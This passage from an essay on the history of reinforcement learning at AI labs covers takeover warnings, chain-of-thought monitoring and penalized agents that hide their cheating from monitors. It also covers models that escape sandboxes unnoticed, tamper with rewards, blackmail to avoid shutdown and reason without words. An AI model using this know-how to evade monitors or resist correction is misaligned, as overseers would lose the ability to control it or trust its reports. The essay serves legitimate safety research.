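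The heads of research at both companies still describe pretraining as the foundation. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, writes that other methods are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. Kaplan gives RL a larger role, writing that it teaches models to solve science problems and write code, and also to be helpful, honest and harmless. RL therefore supplies much of a model's skill and much of its good behaviour, and a laboratory could not easily drop it on safety grounds without replacing both.

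### "The Era of Experience"

David Silver and Richard Sutton argued for the return in the essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (April 2025). They wrote that imitation cannot take a system much beyond human knowledge and that high-quality human data in mathematics, programming and science was running out, so agents should generate their own data by acting. Their main example was AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for proving theorems. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then produced about 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs.

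RLHF did not satisfy Silver and Sutton either, although it is a kind of RL. A rater usually judges an answer before anyone has acted on it, so the model cannot discover a good idea that the rater fails to recognise. They wanted "grounded" rewards, which come from what happens in the world. For a cake recipe, the reward might be whether the person who ate the cake liked it. For a health assistant, it might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. This approach is almost the opposite of MONA, which keeps later consequences out of the reward.

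Silver and Sutton conceded in the essay that an agent which acts for long periods gives people fewer chances to intervene, and that a system which no longer thinks like a human may be harder to interpret. They suggested that the reward could adapt. If a system was making too many paperclips, for example, its reward could change in response to signs of human concern before the system used up the planet's resources. This helps if the agent causes visible trouble while people can still correct it, but it doesn't answer Bostrom's point that a capable agent has reason to protect its present goals.

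The essay did not start the return to large-scale RL, because all five companies had released reasoning models before it appeared. It does show that at least one leading researcher wanted RL for the feature that worried safety researchers most, which is that it is not tied to human ways of doing things. Silver had held similar views in 2021, when language models were becoming dominant, and he has since left DeepMind to start a company devoted to those views.

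### The warnings

The most detailed early warning appeared in July 2022, before ChatGPT, in Ajeya Cotra's essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. Cotra, then an analyst at a grantmaking foundation, imagined a company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex to do almost any job a person can do at a computer. Alex first learns to predict and imitate. Magma then trains it with RL on a wide range of tasks, with rewards that combine human ratings and automatic measures, such as whether a program runs faster.

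The argument has four steps. First, practice on many long tasks makes Alex a good general planner, and it also knows how Magma trains and evaluates it. Second, human raters make mistakes, so a model that misleads them when this raises its ratings will score higher than one that is always honest. Third, if Magma catches and penalizes a deception, Alex learns either to be honest or to avoid being caught, and the training cannot easily separate the two. Fourth, Alex benefits from good behaviour only while people control the rewards. Once Magma has many copies of Alex doing research faster than people can follow, the copies could do better by seizing control of the rewards, or of whatever else they have come to want.

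Cotra assumed that Magma was racing competitors and would use only fairly obvious safety measures. Her claim was about what would happen without specific countermeasures, and she discussed several that might help rather than calling for an end to RL. She forecast the training method well. In 2026 Amodei described RL on an ever wider range of tasks, applied to a model that has learned from text. This is close to what Cotra set out, although programs now supply more of the rewards than she supposed. The accuracy of this first step does not establish whether the later steps in her scenario will follow.

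Abram Demski, a researcher in the theory of AI agents, objected directly to OpenAI's new model in *o1 is a bad idea* (Demski, 2024). Early discussions of AI safety often described machines that carried out instructions disastrously, so he was pleasantly surprised that GPT-4 does not propose to turn the solar system into paperclips when someone asks for a plan to make them. He argued that language models had absorbed ordinary human concepts well enough to do "basically what it looks like" they are doing. Those concepts are only rough copies, however, and they become unreliable under strong optimization. RL applies such optimization by searching for whatever raises the score, including places where the model's idea of a good answer differs from a person's. Demski concluded that RL therefore brings back the old problem of having to specify the goal exactly.

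His second objection was that o1's training could make the model's reasoning harder to read. When someone asks GPT-4 to think step by step, the steps probably help because of what they mean, since nobody trained the model to write steps that help in any other way. o1's training rewards any pattern of words that leads to a better answer. Some of those patterns will be better reasoning, but others could be cues that mean something only to the model, and over time they might amount to a new language.

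*AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* appeared a few weeks later and added that when a model is rewarded for solving problems, the pressure to improve doesn't stop at human ability. A model trained to imitate human writing is under little pressure to exceed that level, because its target is what a person would write.

Readers questioned its author about whether RL for correct answers was the danger. One argued that the classic fears concern systems rewarded for changing the world, whereas o1 was rewarded for answering questions. The author agreed that the first kind was far more dangerous, but expected it to become common soon. Within two months OpenAI was selling an agent that it had trained with RL to browse the web.

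### The case for reasoning in the open

The main reply to both posts was that RL makes more of a model's thinking visible. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token. If a problem needs a long series of steps, each depending on the last, the model has to write at least some of them down and read them back. A bigger network can do more of the work within the computation for a single token, which people can't read. Between two equally capable systems, defenders of RL therefore preferred the one with a weaker network that writes out a long chain of thought.

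OpenAI had made a version of this case when it released o1. It said that a chain of thought lets people "observe the model thinking in a legible way", and that a model that reasons about its safety rules applies them more reliably in unfamiliar situations. When tested with attempts to talk them into breaking their rules, o1-preview responded safely 93 percent of the time and GPT-4o 71 percent.

The reply depends on the written reasoning being faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. A sceptic in the second discussion called the text only a projection of a process that remains hidden. The defenders mostly granted that RL could damage faithfulness, but thought fixing this would be easier than reading a giant network directly. For example, a developer might have another program paraphrase the reasoning at intervals, which would destroy any code hidden in the choice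 of words. Demski accepted that work on faithfulness might be the most promising safety research for the laboratories, given where commercial pressure was taking them. When he remarked that o1 could be seen scheming to deceive, someone asked whether being able to see it wasn't a reason for optimism.

The defender of o1-style training in the second discussion agreed that RL makes a given language model riskier, and gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and its "Thinking" version as an example. The defender preferred RL only when comparing systems of equal ability, but the laboratories both improved the network and lengthened the chain of thought. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen more steeply since February 2026 than in any other period on the company's chart. Pachocki now reports that models are becoming much smarter even without written reasoning, which removes part of the advantage that the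 defender had promised.

Demski and a commenter also disagreed about how much RL it takes to produce a power-seeking agent. Demski contrasted RLHF, where the model gets feedback on every short answer, with chess, where a program gets one result after many moves and learns to take control of the board along the way. He thought o1 was a step towards chess-style training. The commenter replied that chess programs have been superhuman for decades without pursuing goals outside the game, and that training on tasks that last a year or more, with a single reward at the end, would be far too slow to compete. Demski answered that a language model deals with the real world, while a chess program has information only about the board. Laboratories have since moved to longer tasks, but these are still far shorter than a year, so neither prediction has been fully tested.

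Pachocki's 2026 essay supports one part of the critics' case. He writes that, when trained hard enough to achieve very difficult objectives, a model whose thoughts seem well aligned can learn to reason "in a motivated way", bending those thoughts to suit the goal. Demski feared something similar would happen to GPT-4's good sense.

One commenter on Demski's post ranked four designs from safest to least safe: lightly tuned language models inside ordinary software, models with long chains of thought and measures to keep that reasoning faithful, models whose reasoning had turned into jargon, and models that reason without words. The commenter expected the ranking by ability to be exactly the reverse, and predicted that companies would move down the list while finding reasons why each step was fine.

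### Did any laboratory hold back?

The best-known candidate is OpenAI in November 2023, a few months after the RLSlow results. The board dismissed Altman on 17 November, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Five days later, Reuters reported that several researchers had written to the board before the dismissal about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. Reuters linked the letter to a project called Q*, which could solve school mathematics problems. In July 2024, Reuters reported that Q* had become Strawberry, which OpenAI later released as o1. If these reports are right, some staff warned the board about the research that brought RL back.

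There is little good evidence that the alarm affected the board. Reuters had not seen the letter, and a source told The Verge that the board never received one and that research progress had played no part in the dismissal. Emmett Shear, the interim chief executive, wrote within days that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. A law firm later reviewed the dismissal and, according to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, concluded that it resulted from a breakdown of trust and not from concern about safety or the pace of development. OpenAI's new board oversaw that review, so it is not independent evidence, but the old board had appointed Shear, and he had no obvious reason to protect Altman.

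Even if the board read the letter, outsiders can learn little from it without its text. The researchers may have objected to RL, to the speed of progress, or to secrecy. The research continued. Pachocki and Sidor resigned in support of Altman on the night he was dismissed, and all three returned within the week. Pachocki became chief scientist the following May.

Anthropic is the other company that may have held back on RL out of caution, since its founders were safety-minded and nostalgebraist's comparison suggests a delay of a year. But it released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, five months after OpenAI, and Amodei had written a month earlier as though everyone would scale RL as fast as they could. Less computing power or a focus on business software would produce the same delay. In what it has published about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic doesn't give caution about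 RL as a reason for the timing. It said in the announcement only that it had worked less on contest problems and more on its customers' tasks.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI are not known to have declined or postponed large-scale RL between 2023 and 2025 because of the danger of reward maximizers. This is limited evidence that none of them did, because companies rarely announce projects they decide against. The 15 months between the RLSlow results and o1-preview could have included internal arguments that never became public, but the work itself would be expected to take about that long. OpenAI's short pauses in 2026 followed particular incidents, after the method had become standard.

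### An old warning without a buyer

Cotra described the method two years before o1, and the general case against reward maximizers was far older, so these warnings easily pass the timing test. Demski's post and *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* came after o1-preview, so they could only have affected how far the laboratories took the method. The claim that readable reasoning is safer also came early enough. Pachocki writes that OpenAI understood the possible importance of readable reasoning while it was developing reasoning models, and the announcement of o1 confirms that OpenAI had the idea by September 2024.

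The laboratories' stated reasons for turning to RL were benchmark results, a new direction for scaling and the ability to carry out tasks. The announcement of o1 lists safety as a benefit of the method, after the scores, and Amodei's January 2025 account does not mention it. No developer said it had turned to RL to make its models easier to oversee.

To act on the warnings, a company would have had to give up the fastest improvement available while its pretraining was making slow progress, and none is known to have done so. The argument for readable reasoning required no such sacrifice, since it recommended what performance already favoured. It is therefore hard to tell from OpenAI's choice of RL whether the company made this argument sincerely. Its decision to leave the chain of thought unsupervised is a better test, because that did require a sacrifice.

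The clearest evidence of what would have happened without the safety argument for RL comes from OpenAI's rivals. DeepSeek and xAI said little about overseeing a model's reasoning, yet they adopted RL within months of OpenAI, so the argument was not necessary for the method's adoption. Warnings against RL would have had to persuade several competitors at once. A commenter on *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* said there was "approximately a 0% chance" of stopping at pure language models, and was right about the next two years. Pachocki still gives staying at the frontier as OpenAI's reason for pursuing its next goal, having AI automate AI research, though he adds that he does not think the research community should greatly accelerate.

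## The rule against grading a model's written reasoning, 2024–2026

When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it said that it could not train the model's chain of thought to follow company policies or please users. It hoped to one day read that reasoning for signs that a model was manipulating people, and a model rewarded for acceptable thoughts may stop writing down unacceptable ones. Sixteen months earlier, OpenAI had promoted process supervision because it trains a model to produce reasoning that people endorse, but by the time of o1 it saw a danger in such training.

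The rule that OpenAI adopted only keeps the model's written reasoning out of the reward calculation. Laboratories that follow it still reward answers and actions, which changes the reasoning indirectly.

### Two ways to avoid a penalty

Suppose a laboratory has a monitor, a second language model that reads the chain of thought and flags any plan to cheat. The laboratory could use the flags only to alert its staff, or it could also subtract them from the reward:

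$$R = r_{\text{task}} - \lambda m$$

Here $r_{\text{task}}$ is the reward for the task, $m$ is 1 if the monitor flags the reasoning and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty. In a hypothetical programming task, honest attempts pass the tests 40 percent of the time, cheating always passes them, and the penalty is 0.8.

| What the model does | Average task reward | Penalty | Total |
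|---|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Cheats and writes down the plan | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Cheats without writing down the plan | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Without the penalty, both kinds of cheating earn a reward of 1, so the model gains nothing by hiding its plan. The penalty makes open cheating earn less than honest work, as the laboratory intended, but silent cheating now earns the most. What the model learns depends partly on what it happens to try. If it often works honestly and almost never cheats silently, the penalty may make it more honest for a while. The longer training goes on, the more chances it has to try silent cheating and be rewarded for it.

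The number of flags falls whether the model stops cheating or only stops writing about it, so the laboratory can't tell from the flags which has happened. This is an example of Goodhart's law, because the monitor was a good measure of cheating until it became part of the reward.

However, a model can't always leave its cheating out of its written reasoning. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) distinguish between tasks a model can't do without writing out its reasoning and tasks where it only tends to write it out. A model that needs pages of planning to carry out a sabotage has to write the plan down, although it might disguise it, whereas a model that only has to delete one test can do so without mentioning it. Grading the reasoning is therefore most likely to hide the simpler kinds of misbehaviour.

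### OpenAI's test of the argument

OpenAI adopted the rule before publishing any experiment to support it. The company published one in March 2025, in *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models*, by Bowen Baker and five colleagues, including Pachocki.

The team first watched a reasoning model of the same class as o1 during its training. The model received partly finished programs and had to make all their tests pass, alternating between written reasoning and actions such as editing a file. GPT-4o, an older model without this kind of training, monitored it. The reasoning model found two ways to cheat that worked in nearly all the training tasks, and staff had to fix the underlying bugs by hand. The monitor caught far more of the cheating when it could read the reasoning than when it could see only the actions, because the model often stated its intention plainly, with phrases such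 as "Let's hack."

The team then trained one agent with a penalty for reasoning that triggered the monitor, and another without it. The penalized agent cheated less and solved more tasks honestly. But it still cheated, and the monitor missed almost all of the remaining cheating.

In one example, the agent without the penalty wrote that it would add a function to skip every test, and then did so. The penalized agent wrote several paragraphs about what might be wrong with the program, ended with a vague phrase about adapting the test, and replaced the test's check with a command that does nothing. In the LessWrong discussion *OpenAI detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models*, one reader at first suspected that those paragraphs contained a secret code. After others pointed out that the trick was simple enough to need no reasoning, the reader concluded that most of the text was probably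 written for the monitor to read.

The monitor in this second part of the experiment saw only the reasoning, because the researchers wanted to study its effect in isolation. A monitor that also saw the agent's edits could have noticed the disabled test. The result therefore shows that a penalty can make the reasoning uninformative, not that the cheating would escape every check. Two months earlier, in MONA's loan experiment, a penalty for mentioning nationality had similarly led a model to use it covertly.

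Baker and his colleagues strongly advised developers of frontier models against putting strong pressure on the chain of thought. They did not rule out light pressure, which might make a model more capable and better behaved, but urged "extreme caution" because developers would find it hard to notice when a model started to hide its intentions.

### What the laboratories have committed to

The argument spread beyond OpenAI with the July 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues. Its 41 authors included Pachocki, Shane Legg and other staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. Sutskever and Schulman, who had left OpenAI, endorsed it.

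The paper listed direct grading as one of several threats. Another is that long training on outcomes can make the reasoning drift away from ordinary English. A third is spillover from rewards for the answer. The same network writes both the reasoning and the answer, so rewarding answers that look good can make the reasoning look good too, even if no grader reads it. The paper also listed new designs that let a model think without words.

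The paper recommended that developers measure monitorability, publish the results, and consider them when deciding what to train and release. It did not call for an unconditional ban on grading, since a developer might reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability if process supervision greatly improved a model's behaviour. The signatories wrote as individuals, so their signatures did not commit the laboratories that employed them.

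OpenAI has the earliest and clearest policy. Its December 2025 paper *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* describes the chain of thought as a private space in which training teaches the model that it can think what it wants without punishment. OpenAI also wrote in the o1 announcement that it had taught the model its safety rules and how to reason about them, which appears to be an exception. The two statements are compatible if OpenAI taught the rules through examples and did not reward the model's own reasoning for following them. Examples can still have an effect similar to that of rewards, because a model that has seen only well-behaved reasoning may learn that its own should look the same.

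Anthropic's policy is harder to date. When it trained Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, it had not settled whether to keep the reasoning away from its graders. By the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it was reporting cases where graders saw the reasoning as technical errors, so it had adopted some form of the rule by then. Google said in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) that it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning, but the document doesn't show when the practice began. DeepSeek does not fully fit the rule, because its language reward for R1 acted directly on the chain of thought, though it concerned style, not intentions.

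### What it costs

The rule's most direct drawback is a small loss of ability. OpenAI found that an agent penalized for its written reasoning was somewhat better at programming, but judged that the small gain was not worth losing an effective monitor. A company could also save money by rewarding shorter reasoning, or avoid embarrassment by rewarding reasoning free of offensive content, but Korbak and colleagues count both as direct supervision.

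The rule also makes it harder to show customers the reasoning, because a model whose reasoning isn't graded will sometimes write things a company doesn't want to publish. OpenAI instead showed o1's users a summary written by another model. It gave user experience, competitive advantage and monitoring as reasons for hiding the original. Rivals can train their own models on visible reasoning, so hiding it protected OpenAI's business as well as its reputation. But these commercial reasons don't explain why OpenAI left the reasoning ungraded, since a company could easily grade reasoning that it hides.

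Customers lose useful information when they can't see a model's reasoning. In the LessWrong discussion, nostalgebraist described struggling with a task on OpenAI's o3-mini and then solving it with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose visible reasoning showed that the model needed room to write more. Displaying the reasoning gave Anthropic an advantage with this user, but by May 2026 that advantage had shrunk. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of what AI companies let their customers control, found that OpenAI still offered only summaries and that Anthropic left out the reasoning by default for its most powerful models.

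These drawbacks are modest. The rule did not require any laboratory to give up reinforcement learning or the scores that came with it.

### Grading by accident

A laboratory that adopts the rule can still break it by accident. Modern training uses thousands of tasks, often built by separate teams. In many of them, a language model assigns the reward after reading a record of the attempt, which includes the reasoning unless someone removes it.

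Anthropic's graders saw models' written reasoning by mistake several times. In spring 2026 the company disclosed that graders had seen the chain of thought in about 8 percent of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It occurred only in tasks that used a computer's graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. A separate error had exposed the reasoning in under 0.01 percent of Opus 4.6's samples, near the end of its training.

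Staff of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI control, reviewed these cases in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. They estimated that someone could have found the larger error in a few hours by checking a hundred random examples of what the graders received, and that a couple of person-weeks would have been enough to build a fairly reliable safeguard. They pointed out that Anthropic relied little on the chain of thought when it argued that its models were safe, so protecting it had not been a top priority. They thanked Anthropic for disclosing the errors, but worried mainly that a company that repeatedly makes this kind of mistake could make a worse one when its models are more dangerous.

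One commenter doubted that the exposure did any harm, because a grader checking whether a model has completed an office task doesn't need to see the model's reasoning. Another replied that a grader told to judge the whole attempt would mark down a stated plan to cheat. A later comparison partly supports the first commenter. The error affected 7.8 percent of episodes for Claude Opus 4.7 and far fewer for Opus 4.8, yet the reduction had no significant effect on how often the model got past monitors in one set of tests, or on a separate measure of monitorability. But the two models also differed in other ways, and Opus 4.8 could have inherited habits from its predecessors.

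Researchers at Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem. But in May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made the same mistake, affecting under 3.8 percent of samples in the worst case. It found the mistake by building a program that automatically detects grading of written reasoning and running it on past training.

OpenAI concluded that the accidental grading had probably done little damage, and it showed Redwood Research a draft before publishing. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes OpenAI's evidence. Graders that could see the reasoning gave about the same rewards as graders that could not. The models' monitorability scores stayed roughly level during the affected part of training. For one model, GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI repeated the training without the error and got a similar score. It also ran experiments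 in which it deliberately graded the reasoning, most of them with more affected samples than any released model had. The properties of the reasoning that it measured barely changed.

The reviewer accepted most of this and wrote that it removed about 80 percent of the added concern about releasing the models. The remaining doubt is about rare statements. Suppose a model mentions a wish for power in one of every thousand affected attempts, and the grader lowers its score only then. In GPT-5.4 Thinking, where 1.5 percent of attempts were affected, that would be 15 attempts in a million. A comparison of average rewards would miss an effect that small, but over a very long training run the lower scores might still teach the model to stop mentioning the wish. Redwood estimated a chance of perhaps 3 percent that the training had suppressed something of this kind.

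Outsiders can't narrow that down much, because it depends on how much reinforcement learning OpenAI used, which the company keeps secret. The reviewer also noted that the post would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of choosing its evidence selectively. OpenAI did add answers to the reviewer's most important questions before publishing, so its account received more outside scrutiny than most training decisions do.

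The clearest harm came from an accident at Google. In the run it described in October 2026, a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61 percent less often, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Graders at Anthropic and OpenAI could see the reasoning but may have mostly ignored it, whereas Google's training specifically punished what the model wrote. OpenAI's 2025 experiment did the same and had a similar effect.

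### Thinking without words

The rule protects written reasoning only as long as the model needs to write out its reasoning. A transformer must write out intermediate steps to solve hard problems, because information passes through a fixed number of layers before each word is produced. Researchers have built some networks that avoid this limit by passing a list of numbers, instead of a word, from one step to the next. Others, called looped or recurrent-depth transformers, send information through the same layers several times before producing a word. Both designs let a model do more reasoning that people can't read.

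In March 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had started the LessWrong discussion, predicted that researchers would find that such designs improved performance. Executives would then have to choose between giving up readable reasoning and falling behind. He thought companies could in principle agree with one another, or with governments, to keep the reasoning readable, but he expected most to give it up.

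About eighteen months later, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built GPT-6 Astra with a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood said that, if true, this might be the worst development for AI safety so far (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Pachocki answered that OpenAI was committed to keeping the chain of thought interpretable (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*). Greenblatt and Pachocki had both signed the July 2025 paper, which asked developers to consider whether to go ahead with such a design and to document the decision if they released the model.

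OpenAI has not confirmed the looped design. Before releasing Astra, it published its finding that the model showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" and could do many more tasks without writing anything down. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) concludes that damage to a company's reputation may not be enough to preserve readable reasoning. Its comparison of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind found that none of them publishes everything outsiders would need to follow the trend. OpenAI met the paper's request for disclosure, at least about the effects, but still released the model.

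No laboratory is publicly known to have rejected a more capable design because its reasoning would be unreadable. Some may have done so privately, and Davies and Bearman note that no frontier model has been confirmed to reason entirely without text. But networks that reason this way are still mostly research prototypes, so laboratories may not have had a competitive one to reject.

### Harder to monitor without any grading

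Evidence from late 2026 suggests that ordinary progress is reducing monitorability faster than accidental grading has. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines models before release. The institute found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than it had expected.

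One test measured the difficulty of the mathematics problems a model can solve without writing any steps. Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Models may therefore no longer need written planning for misbehaviour that once required it, in which case their written reasoning will reveal the misbehaviour only if they write out their thinking by habit.

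The institute also asked models to leave certain things out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. In March 2026 OpenAI still described its models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor and treated deliberate control of that reasoning as a future risk. By September it reported that Astra had substantially more control over its reasoning than its predecessors. After adjusting for the length of the reasoning, Google found no such increase in Gemini 4 Argon. A model that can reshape its reasoning on request won't necessarily do so unprompted, and the institute gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

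In a third test, models tried to escape from simulated sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what a program can reach. The monitor saw only their actions, not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards escaped unnoticed in 45 percent of the attempts it made, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that needed the most complicated actions. The test didn't examine the chain of thought directly, but it suggests that readable reasoning is becoming more valuable, while also becoming less dependable.

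Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) that models' ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining. Pretraining has improved unusually fast since early 2026, and a rule about what graders may see during reinforcement learning does not slow that improvement. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies flawed rewards as a separate cause of unmonitorable reasoning.

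If monitorability declines even when labs leave the reasoning alone, doing so may no longer be the best way to protect it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes the opposite approach, training a model so that its chain of thought gives a reader more information about what the model will do. This training improved monitorability whether or not a model's reasoning had become less informative. It violates OpenAI's rule as written but serves the rule's purpose. It is still unknown whether the gains would survive further training, or hold in a model that was actively trying to evade its monitor.

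### A safety argument that changed a training detail

The argument came before the policy. Kokotajlo recalled discussions inside OpenAI by 2023 in which people predicted that penalizing a model's bad thoughts would only hide them. He deserves some of the credit for the idea and this is his own recollection, but the o1 announcement confirms that OpenAI had the idea by September 2024, six months before it published the experiment. OpenAI gave this reason publicly when it announced the policy, and repeated it in more detail once it had evidence. Laboratories explained few of the other decisions in this history so directly at the time.

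OpenAI gave up only a modest improvement and some control over what its models write, and it had commercial reasons to hide the reasoning anyway. Anthropic's repeated errors suggest that it was unwilling to put even a few weeks of work into following the rule until after the harm had occurred. OpenAI kept Astra, a better model, even though its reasoning was less readable.

Without the safety argument, the laboratories might have trained their models in much the same way for mathematics and programming, where a program can check an answer without seeing how the model reached it. DeepSeek left the content of R1's reasoning ungraded because it distrusted learned judges, not to help with monitoring. The argument matters more where a language model does the grading. Accidents have shown that these graders easily end up reading the reasoning unless somebody prevents it. Anthropic graded Claude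 Opus 4's reasoning when the company's priorities were unclear, and later treated the same practice as a mistake. OpenAI would very likely have trained o1 to keep its thoughts presentable, as it does with its models' answers, if nobody there had argued against it.

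## What laboratories changed after trained models misbehaved, 2025–2026

Early warnings about reward maximizers were about machines that did not exist yet, but by 2025 the laboratories' own models were misbehaving. Anthropic discovered late in the training of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that the model tended to reward hack. Its next models, the Claude 4 family, sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers in tests to prevent a shutdown. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code.

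Anthropic responded mainly by changing the tasks and examples its models learn from. OpenAI's best-known response was to stop part of its training twice and restart it under stricter rules.

### From cheating to wider misbehaviour

Some of the laboratories' reinforcement learning (RL) environments contain mistakes that let a model score well without doing the task. A model that finds such a mistake might learn only that trick, or it might learn a general habit of getting the score by any means.

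In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaved in other ways. Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute then tested for the same effect outside Anthropic's training systems and found some of it (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, 2026).

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a later experiment. The company trained one of its larger models on 80 real RL environments where a model had cheated during a real training run or reviewers had found a way to cheat. Researchers then put the model into simulations based partly on that summer's security incidents. Another language model supplied the computers' responses, so nothing real was at risk.

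The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated systems, including those of outside companies. It would also tamper with its own reward function, and it repeatedly tried to get around monitoring in order to cheat. Before this training, the model did not go nearly as far, and neither did several released Claude models. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had warned in 2016 that a capable enough agent might interfere with whatever computes its reward. Anthropic's model would do this after training on ordinary, badly built tasks.

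The experiment used only flawed environments, which make up a small share of normal training, so it shows what frequent cheating during training can do, but not how much cheating contributed to real incidents. When Anthropic later investigated four cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real systems, it found no single cause in the training. One of the faults was Claude's tendency to explain away evidence that a supposedly simulated internet was real. That tendency did not grow during RL, which suggests that the environments did not directly reward it.

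### Telling the model that cheating is allowed

One remedy is to change the instructions for a flawed task rather than the task itself. In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training to take the shortcut that the task allows, then omit that instruction when people use the model. Anthropic gives the example of a model trained on demonstrations of cheating on software tests. If the training prompts ask for the cheating, the model doesn't learn to cheat when nobody asks.

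Two papers from October 2025 share the title *Inoculation Prompting*. The one with the subtitle "Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment", *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), sketches a mathematical explanation. In simplified form, a trait changes as follows:

$$T_{\text{after}} = T_0 + k\,(T^* - T_s)$$

Here $T_0$ is how strongly the model shows the trait under ordinary prompts, $T_s$ is how strongly it does so under the special prompt, and $T^*$ is the level the reward favours. The number $k$, usually between 0 and 1, is the share of the change that carries over to ordinary use.

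Suppose a model cheats on 10 percent of tasks under an ordinary prompt and on 90 percent under a special prompt that tells it to cheat, and the reward always favours cheating. Training under the ordinary prompt would raise its cheating to 100 percent. Training under the special prompt can add only 10 points, and if 80 percent of that gain carries over to ordinary use ($k = 0.8$), ordinary cheating rises only to 18 percent. Useful skills can improve more because the special prompt does not raise them beforehand. If the model solves 40 percent of tasks under either prompt and training under the special prompt raises that to 90 percent, its ordinary success rate rises to 80 percent. With $k = 0.2$ it would reach only 50 percent, so the researchers kept their prompts simple to help the training carry over.

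The other paper, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), tested three narrow sets of training examples that make a model misbehave more widely. Adding the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training almost completely prevented the wider misbehaviour, and the model still learned the narrow behaviour in the examples.

These results complicate the classic argument. Two training runs can use the same reward and reinforce the same behaviour, yet only one produces a model with a general habit of wrongdoing, because the instructions gave the behaviour a different meaning. A designer therefore can't predict from the reward alone how a model will turn out. The technique is also limited because it contains the damage from a bad reward without correcting the reward.

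It is unclear how widely laboratories use inoculation prompting on released models. Anthropic's August 2026 account of its efforts against cheating doesn't mention the technique. It describes finding and repairing flawed environments, which is more laborious.

### Repairing the environments

In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive disclaimers because these earned a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic returned to a version saved before these habits appeared and changed the training environments that had caused them.

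By spring Anthropic was building training environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month, partly because it had discovered that it was accidentally grading models' written reasoning. Staff flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use for faults such as opportunities to cheat and tasks that did not work. They returned these environments to training only after repairs. Some flawed environments still passed review, in part because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

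Anthropic suspects that this repair work prevented worse incidents and that its flaws contributed to the ones that happened. The 80-environment experiment makes both claims plausible. But Anthropic has an interest in the first claim, and nobody can check it by rerunning the company's production training without the repairs.

### Teaching reasons as well as behaviour

The blackmail in the Claude 4 tests had a different cause. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether Anthropic's training had accidentally encouraged it, but concluded that the main problem was a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations in which the model had no tools. When a test let the model act, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining and continued the prompt as a dramatic story about an AI. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the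 story had a name other than Claude. The problem seems to have come from the text used in pretraining, although critics of RL had often treated text prediction as the safer part of training.

The researchers added different kinds of examples to the training of Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved, on average, across three tests involving blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

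| What the added examples showed | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | None | 22% |
| An AI behaving well in dilemmas like the tests | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with the AI explaining its values | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million tokens | 1% |
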